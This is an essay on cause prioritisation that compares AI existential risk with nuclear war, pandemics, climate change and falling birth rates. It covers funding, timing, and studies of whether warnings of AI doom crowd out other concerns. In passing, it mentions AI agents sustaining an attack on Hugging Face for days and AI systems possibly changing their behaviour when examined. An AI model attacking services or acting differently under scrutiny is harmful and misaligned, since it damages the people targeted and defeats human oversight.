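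Nobody has a good total for spending on pandemic preparedness. National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025) reports that neither countries nor international bodies track it well, and proposes a minimum of $15 billion a year in international financing. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) gives IHME's estimate that all health aid fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion. According to OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026), low-income countries, where the risk of outbreaks is highest, had less than a thirtieth as much preparedness spending per person as advanced economies. An extra dollar might therefore do far more in Malawi than in Germany, a difference that a single figure for pandemics would not show.

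Judged by private giving alone, nuclear war now looks like the most neglected of the four risks. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear security, has left the field, and AI safety funders expect to give at least 35 times as much in 2026 as nuclear funders gave in the early 2020s. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters of 2022 that nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and who cares mainly about people alive today, has a good case for giving the next private dollar to nuclear risk. The main doubt is how much the money could achieve, because nine governments make the decisions that matter most and a charity can influence them only slightly.

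### Whether AI risk is still neglected

Money for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. Marcus's guess that people worried about doom had raised close to a billion dollars in all now looks low. Private giving is also outpacing the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme, which came to at most $10 billion over ten years.

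If every doubling of money solves the same share of the problem, the rise from $550 million to $1.8 billion cuts the value of the next dollar by more than two thirds. An argument for AI safety donations that was right in 2024 may therefore be out of date. Coefficient Giving replies, in effect, that the supply of good projects has grown too. It recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, and says its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff. But a funder's enthusiasm for its grants is weak evidence that they reduce the risk, and Coefficient Giving calls the dollar figures only a proxy.

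Much more money may be coming. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company and mentions AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the fund.

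The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the large AI safety donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. One person Chen consulted suggested that such a loss might not matter, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is only partly reassuring, since share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving, as happened with internet companies in 2000.

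AI safety is shorter of people than of money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas like policy and advocacy. The count relies on staff pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the count, and calculated that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Even with 2,200 people, the private grants expected for 2026 come to about $800,000 per person. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That seems too low unless she means the companies' own staff, but either way the field is tiny. AI safety is still much more neglected as a career for capable people than as a cause for donors.

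News coverage is harder to judge. The CARMA study of AI coverage in the summer of 2026 didn't count articles about climate change. The University of Colorado's Media and Climate Change Observatory counts newspaper coverage of climate change around the world, but it uses its own choice of papers and search terms, so any difference between the two totals would mostly reflect those choices. A fair comparison would also have to separate coverage of AI doom from coverage of job losses, fraud and other AI harms.

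A warning that drew 100 million views already has plenty of attention. Repeating it will probably achieve less than the first warning did, while a headline about a risk most people have never heard of, such as mirror bacteria, might achieve more.

### Acting first on what may come first

A separate argument for putting AI first is that it may strike sooner, which could matter even if it is neither the biggest danger nor the most neglected. Suppose that two dangers each take ten years of work to prevent, and that the world can work on only one at a time. One will strike in ten years and the other in forty. The world can prevent both only by starting with the earlier one, even if the later one is ten times as bad.

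How well this fits AI depends on when powerful systems will arrive, and informed people disagree by decades. 80,000 Hours thinks companies could plausibly develop AGI within ten years. It considers 2030–35 more likely than the years before 2030, but doesn't think either period is more likely than not. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel on when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Todd's review of recent forecasts gives reason to suspect that those dates are too late.

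| Danger | When it could strike | What a year's delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI doom | Perhaps within a few years, perhaps after 2050 | Little or everything, depending on whether the system arrives in that year |
| Nuclear war | Any day | One year's risk, about 0.05% on the superforecasters' figures |
| Pandemic | Any year | One year's risk |
| Climate change | Already under way, and worse for centuries | Extra warming that is very hard to reverse |
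| Falling birth rates | Over several generations | Fewer potential parents later |

The timing argument is strongest against falling birth rates, which leave many decades in which to act. It is weaker against climate change, because today's emissions will keep warming the planet long after people start to address the problem. It hardly works against nuclear war and pandemics, since either could come before powerful AI does. For those risks, supporters of putting AI first need a different argument. The chance of nuclear war is spread over the whole century, so work that starts in 2040 can still prevent most of it, whereas work on controlling a superintelligence may be useless once the superintelligence exists. Laws and habits also tend to become harder to change, and 80,000 Hours lists the chance to influence them early as one of its reasons for acting soon.

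### The case for waiting

The same uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson agreed that AI would eventually deserve a fair amount of effort but thought it was too early. He argued that people would understand the problem better later and that resources saved now would grow. He said you want to build a field just before you need it, and compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to start a research field on nuclear war.

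The main exception Hanson allowed was for progress that arrives unevenly. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average but could appear in a single leap at any time, the chance in any given year is 1 in 200, which he accepted was high enough to justify preparing immediately. If progress comes in many small steps instead, people can see roughly how far along they are. Hanson thought most innovation came in small steps, pointing to measures such as how often researchers cite one another's papers. He put human-level AI at least a century away, and said that experienced researchers uniformly agreed it wasn't close.

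That forecast now looks too late. The 2026 panel's medians are about 70 years earlier than the earliest date Hanson thought likely. OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for several days, a very different feat from the board-game play that impressed people in 2019. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the attack, depended on early philanthropy. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger is defending his own grants, but no one can assemble a research group with years of experience in the week after an attack.

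Parts of Hanson's argument have held up better. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and the Hugging Face attack was one. He also thought that useful safety work needs real designs to examine, which researchers now have. Someone who agreed with him in 2019 could therefore consistently support a large effort today. Hanson also worried that after years of premature warnings, the public would ignore a real one. So far, the response to Coxon is evidence against that, even though several earlier resignations had made little impression.

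### From public alarm to policy

If attention can produce useful rules, AI risk is more tractable than it would be as a purely technical problem. Events in the autumn of 2026 were a test of this. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 4 October he announced a task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

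Governments can act on AI within weeks, which many people would have doubted in August. It is less clear that the alarm caused them to act. The Hugging Face attack had already given officials a reason to worry, and companies may have preferred voluntary commitments to the laws that Sanders and others wanted. Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 reached far fewer people and no accord followed, which fits the idea that attention matters, but AI systems were also much weaker then.

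No one knows yet whether the measures will make AI safer. The auditors' deadline falls a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. Several of the companies had safety teams long before the accord. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which suggests a limit on how far the administration will go. If a company delayed or changed a model because an auditor objected, that would be better evidence that the measures improve safety.

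Attention to asteroids did lead to a measurable drop in risk. In July 1994 astronomers and the public watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and within days a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a search for large objects that could hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted a target of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers passed it a little late, by 2011. Each asteroid they found and ruled out made an unexpected impact less likely, and the search cost only a few million dollars a year for much of that time.

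No one can say what share of the AI problem a new audit solves, so the tractability ratio for AI rests on judgement. Astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids they had yet to find, but AI policy has no similar count. AI systems, unlike asteroids, may also change their behaviour when examined.

### Concentrating on AI or spreading the effort

80,000 Hours has applied this reasoning to itself. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still giving advice on many other problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that nearly all its new work would go towards making the arrival of AGI go well. Its reasons were that AGI might come soon, that few people were working on the risks and that it lacked the staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else. It kept its older articles online and continued to list some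 jobs in other fields. It admitted that those fields would become more neglected as a result, and described the decision as a bet.

A reader called Rocky objected that newer and smaller groups couldn't quickly replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and a trusted name. She would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. She also questioned the reasoning about urgency, arguing that if powerful AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. In its reply, 80,000 Hours (2025) agreed that such work was very important and didn't rule out a separate site. But it said it was choosing how to use its existing staff and website, and that its current site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was.

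Another reader, untanglerfish, asked for a commitment to return to the broader approach if progress fell short of some stated benchmark by 2030. Part of the original case has already weakened. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" in early 2026. It kept the strategy, which is reasonable if ten years is still short enough to justify it. But without a benchmark set in advance, outsiders can't easily tell what would show that the strategy had failed.

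The decision is also easier to defend for one careers adviser than for a whole society. A small organisation gains from specialising, and others can cover the problems it leaves out. If every adviser, donor and ministry made the same choice, nobody would be left to cover them. 80,000 Hours itself doesn't think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

Coefficient Giving spreads its money instead. In a newsletter, staff member Jeremy Klemin lists "worldview diversification" among the concepts essential to its grants. This means dividing a budget among several sets of moral and factual beliefs, such as one that gives great weight to future generations and one that favours proven help for poor people today. Each share then goes to whatever looks best under that set of beliefs.

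A simple model shows why a donor might set each cause's share of the budget beforehand. Suppose the donor sees a 60% chance that AI safety is the right cause and a 40% chance that global health is. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of good in whichever cause is right, the best split is 60% to AI safety and 40% to global health. But if the donor thinks success in AI safety would be worth a thousand times as much, the same calculation gives global health less than 0.1% of the budget. A donor can therefore end up spending nearly everything on a view that involves enormous stakes, even if they only half believe it. Setting the shares beforehand prevents this, but the donor has to choose them by judgement.

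Coefficient Giving now devotes a much larger share of its giving to AI. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it gave over $1 billion in 2025, about a third of which was the $351 million for AI safety. It is on course to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for AI. Its giving to other causes has grown too, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had committed that sum to saving and improving lives in the present. Coefficient Giving still allocates much of the rest according to how neglected a cause is. Berger told Smith that it doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because the cause is "not as neglected" as others.

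## Whether warnings of AI doom crowd out other concerns

Putting AI first is a good idea only if the extra effort doesn't take too much away from other problems. Many critics argue that warnings of doom already do, because people and institutions can attend to only a few problems at once and AI doom takes a large share of that attention from more pressing ones. Economists call this crowding out. It could happen even if the danger from AI is real, since a real danger can still get too much attention.

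### What the critics say is lost

The fullest version of the charge is *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can't study every risk. People also take cues from one another about what to focus on, so a popular subject tends to become more popular. Richards and colleagues expected talk of extinction to draw attention away from AI's present harms, such as surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, and from "climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or migration crises".

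They also worried that, even if warnings of doom don't draw attention away from other concerns, rules designed for superintelligence could get in the way of other rules. For example, stopping companies from releasing their models openly might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues objected to making research on extinction a global priority, though they didn't want it to stop. They compared the risk to asteroid strikes, on which the world spends little because clean energy is more urgent. The comparison doesn't support their argument much, because the search for large asteroids cost so little that it can hardly have held back clean energy.

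Most of the critics in the autumn of 2026 were concerned with AI's present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centres and AI weapons. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), complained that executives market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Marcus makes a separate complaint, that the alarm enriches AI companies. Investors could "toss in billions more" even if other concerns got as much attention as before.

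Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that people are so fixated on superintelligence that they forget the damage flawed systems are doing. In one example, taken from a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off before officials noticed the mistake. The case is a present harm, but it could have led to a war between nuclear powers, so concern about present harms isn't always separate from concern about catastrophe.

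*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls these complaints the Distraction Argument. The paper includes Thorstad among the people who have made the argument, and reports his claim that politicians also use talk of extinction to distract from their own failures.

Some people who fear extinction also take present harms seriously. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, and in a reply to Gebru he still ranked extinction first. His example is evidence that the two worries can coexist, though it doesn't show how most people behave.

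Warnings of AI doom might crowd out concern about other AI problems, or about risks outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and failing institutions. The effect on risks outside AI matters more for deciding whether AI doom should take priority, but nearly all the direct evidence is about the effect on other AI problems.

### Why attention might be limited

In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave the best-known account of how problems compete for public attention. They described newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations as public arenas, each with a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a committee has only so many days for hearings. Dramatic and new problems have an advantage, but people get bored with a problem they hear about too often. The people who run these arenas also watch one another, so a problem that gets attention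 in one is likely to get it in the others.

In 1992 the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed that public agendas are zero-sum, meaning that one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. He tested the idea on American opinion about the Gulf War, the recession and the budget deficit. However, pollsters often measure the public agenda by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. If each person gives one answer, one issue's share of the answers can grow only if another's shrinks, even if people are just as worried about the other issue as before.

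The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so greater worry about one threat leaves less for the others. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) applies this idea to AI and climate change. Agar and Vilaça compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which people love, and climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered but hardly anyone cares about. Films like *Terminator 2* have made killer machines exciting, and Agar and Vilaça fear that people therefore worry too much about AI and too little about the climate.

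The paper usefully distinguishes worry that grows because of new evidence, such as ChatGPT's abilities, which justified somewhat more worry about AI, from worry that grows because of a good Hollywood film about robots. But it offers no data on whether worry about AI has reduced worry about climate change, and it doesn't estimate how much worry AI deserves. It also accepts that although one person's capacity is limited, eight billion people can divide the work, with some worrying about the climate while others look for cancer treatments, so society doesn't have to neglect anything.

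The argument also has a gap. In the quoted passage, Weber writes that "the amount of attention available to anyone" is small, but this doesn't support a conclusion about worry, because a person can stop reading about a danger and remain just as afraid of it.

### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic was a good test of both ideas because a frightening new threat took over the news within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that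 climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

Even after about three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents in the second survey thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for COVID-19. They were almost evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to Britain.

Attention to climate change, by contrast, fell in 2020. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% from March to August. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of climate stories on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and droughts, then dropped again.

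In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. The result is more persuasive because it counts against the theory of one of the paper's co-authors, Weber.

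However, research after the 2008 recession found that economic trouble had reduced concern about the climate, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry in the years after the recession. If they are right, newer or less familiar dangers might be easier to displace, including mirror bacteria, which few people have a settled fear of.

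The word "covid" rose from almost zero to 1.511% of British tweets, while "climate" fell by 0.081 percentage points. Climate change therefore supplied only about a twentieth of the attention that COVID-19 gained. But it lost 56% of its own share, while all other subjects together lost only about 1.4% of theirs. Public threats may compete mainly with each other for attention, rather than with subjects such as football and gossip. Or something else may have reduced talk about the climate, such as the end of the mass protests that had kept it in the news in 2019.

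It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to AI. The pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, while most warnings of AI doom are about something people have to imagine. If COVID-19 barely reduced worry about climate change, a resignation post on X probably won't reduce it much either, but it could still displace some public discussion of the climate.

### Doom headlines and AI's present harms

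Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test of whether warnings of AI doom distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

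Participants then rated various outcomes. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The likelihood question asked how likely an outcome was in the next ten years, and the impact question asked how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi separated these questions after the first experiment because they realised that "capability" might mix up likelihood and impact.

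The table shows how the doom headlines changed the average ratings. The number in brackets is the adjusted P value, which is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
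| The same, 1–10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, but only the February increase was statistically clear. In the June experiment, every group, including people who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely.

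In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. The fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result is very close to what the critics predict, but the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Based on the June P value, the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiments can't exclude a small one.

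In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of present problems, which is a weaker claim than the one in the article's title.

The experiments also leave much untested. Participants read five short items once, while someone who follows the news might see hundreds over a year. They were asked what AI could do and how much it would matter, but a person could still think biased software is harmful and stop writing to their representative about it. The participants were also members of the public, who don't decide what goes on a front page or which bill gets a hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly says that the results weaken the claim about individuals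 but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The published results don't cover dangers other than AI. Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" among the 19 outcomes they measured, but the article gives no results for it. Their data are public, so anyone who wants to test whether warnings of AI doom crowd out concern about other dangers could start there.

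### Editors, legislators and funders

Attention is probably more limited in institutions than in individuals, because a summit has only so many sessions. The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Of its four roundtable discussions about risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered harms to democracy, human rights and equality. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with problems such as bias and misinformation. That division of work was reasonable only if those bodies also got enough attention.

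*Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It notes that the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference.

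Foundations also committed new money to work on AI's present harms after the warnings of spring 2023, when Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The foundations may have begun planning these commitments before the warnings.

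Google searches don't show much displacement either. Data from January 2022 to late 2023 cover searches for existential risk and for 14 related topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several well-known critics of the industry. After allowing for general interest in AI, ten of the topics showed no clear relationship with interest in existential risk. Two rose as it rose and two fell, with copyright falling most. The effects were small, and other events could easily have caused them.

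The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once argued that warnings of AI doom distract from other concerns, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the warnings had not affected either individual opinions or the groups that lobby for policy in the way he had feared. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often helped each other's causes, even though they did not want to work together.

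This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing rapidly after the release of ChatGPT, so work on present harms might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence does count against the strongest claim, that warnings of doom crowded out all other concerns.

Evidence on whether warnings of AI doom crowd out other AI concerns is a much weaker guide to their effect on concern about climate change or nuclear war. Someone who reads a story about AI killing everyone may go on to read one about AI and jobs, because both are about AI, but has no similar reason to turn to one about missile treaties. Attention to one AI cause may therefore help other AI causes at the expense of unrelated ones, and campaigners on both sides of the AI debate would be unlikely to notice.

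The clearest known case of AI displacing attention to other dangers is 80,000 Hours' change of strategy, but the organization made that choice deliberately, so "distraction" is a poor name for it. Coefficient Giving expanded its AI work without cutting other causes, probably because its budget was growing, whereas 80,000 Hours had to divide a limited staff.

### Whether fear of extinction moves people to act

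A warning of AI doom that takes attention from other problems might still be worthwhile if it leads people to demand better rules. The worst outcome would be a warning that gets heavy news coverage but leads to no change.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think this is close to what has happened. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. But they argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. They point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction, then rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

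In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

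Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how persuasive each one is. The last-place theme might still persuade many people, or the winner very few. Participants didn't have to sign anything, so the test didn't measure whether a message leads people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own employment with political action and tended to think that retraining was up to them, which is a problem for the recommended message. And with only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can badly distort a theme's score. The score for mental health, for example, was pulled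 down by a single line about an AI therapist.

The response to Coxon eleven months later suggests another limitation of the test, which didn't vary who delivered the message. His warning about extinction reached far more people than most campaigns about jobs do, but he was an insider giving up his job, while the survey used anonymous slogans.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people responded to hearing a warning of AI doom in person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments and questioned him for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

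About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher chance afterwards | Gave a lower chance afterwards |
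|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because they learned something or because they had heard only one speaker. The experts' 20% is only two people. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and the matched results leave out about half the audience, which would include anyone who walked out unimpressed.

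The audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including that people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk.

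The survey doesn't show whether warnings of AI doom crowd out other concerns, because respondents could agree with its sentence without giving anything up. It also didn't record what people did the following week. It shows that an hour of argument can make an interested audience more worried, but not that it makes them act.

The two studies give the critics less support than they might expect. If extinction is the least compelling message about AI, warnings about it are probably not distracting most people from other subjects. Some of the people most worried about extinction, such as Trippenbach and colleagues, now recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

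### What would settle the question

A good experiment on whether warnings of AI doom crowd out concern about non-AI risks would closely resemble Hoes and Gilardi's, but with different questions at the end. Some participants would read about AI doom several times a week for a month, while others read about AI's benefits or an unrelated topic. Researchers would then ask everyone about climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and failing institutions, and ask again two months later.

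Researchers would need to ask people both to rate each danger separately and to divide 100 points among the dangers. If they used only ratings, every rating could rise at once, and a loss of priority may go unnoticed. If they used only points, as in Zhu's polls, any increase for AI would have to come from other dangers. With both, researchers could see whether people became less concerned about climate change or just had to take the points from somewhere. Letting participants divide a real donation would be better still.

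A study of whether warnings of AI doom reduce other concerns would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. Evensen and colleagues found only one fall in climate worry during the pandemic, of 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 2,000 people per group. Even an effect too small for such a study to detect could matter if it affected a whole electorate.

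Changes in public opinion are easier to track. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Climate change was named by 58%, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction by 42%, pandemics by 37%, and AI by only 9%. Repeating the survey would show whether AI has risen and which dangers have fallen, though the limit of three answers again means that some must fall if AI rises.

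Experiments on the public can't show what editors and legislators do, but Coxon's post is a useful natural experiment for studying them because its timing had nothing to do with the climate or nuclear weapons. Suppose that television news in countries where the post was a major story cut its climate coverage from ten minutes a week to eight, while countries that barely reported it went from ten minutes to nine. The post would then account for about one of the two lost minutes. Researchers could make the same comparison for parliamentary questions, committee hearings and grants. The post's effect would be hardest to isolate in the United States, where midterm elections followed within two months and displaced news of all kinds.

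The difficulty of testing for crowding out varies by danger. Climate change gets plenty of coverage to count. Nuclear weapons get so few hearings and grants that a change of two or three could be chance, so researchers might learn more by asking the few officials and funders involved what they would otherwise have worked on. Failing institutions are harder still to study because no single search term covers corrupt courts, weak civil services and falling trust, so researchers would have to agree on a list of topics before looking at the data. They might find that AI warnings increase concern about institutions, since many of the warnings are about governments that can't control powerful companies.

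Even if warnings of AI doom crowd out other concerns, the exchange is not necessarily a bad one. Suppose every twenty minutes of news about AI doom displaced one minute about climate change, the ratio the British tweets suggest for COVID-19. A minute of climate news would then have to do twenty times as much good as a minute of AI doom news for that loss alone to cancel the benefit. Whether it does depends largely on how likely doom is, which studies of attention cannot settle.

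## The case for putting cultural drift and falling birth rates first

Robin Hanson, who thought in 2019 that it was too early for much work on AI safety, now spends much of his time on cultural drift, a danger he struggles to get anyone to discuss. He believes that humanity has broken the process that kept its cultures healthy and that a decline lasting several centuries will follow. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom so far. His fullest account is a long interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso also fear a shrinking population, but their case doesn't depend on a theory of culture and could be right even if Hanson is wrong.

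### How a culture could stop adapting

Hanson credits human success mainly to people's ability to copy one another. Customs that help a group survive, grow or attract imitators become more common, while those that harm it tend to die out with it. This is natural selection acting on habits instead of genes, and it works faster because people can copy anyone, including people their own age.

A firm can try new software on its own, and rivals will copy it if it works, but one couple can't change the age at which their society expects people to marry, or how much attention it expects parents to give each child. Such norms are only really tested when societies with different norms compete, and Hanson thinks this competition matters more than the small-scale kind. His evidence is mostly analogy. More of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs, which hold many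 small species, than from large open ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than those with a few giants. When his interviewer asked how big the biological effect was, Hanson called it substantial but couldn't give a figure.

Competition keeps shared norms healthy only under certain conditions, and Hanson thinks that all of them have become worse since 1700.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
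|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, with a single elite culture spanning them |
| Selection | War, famine and disease soon finished off villages with harmful customs | Wealth, health and peace keep nearly every culture alive |
| Change in circumstances | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles about every 20 years |
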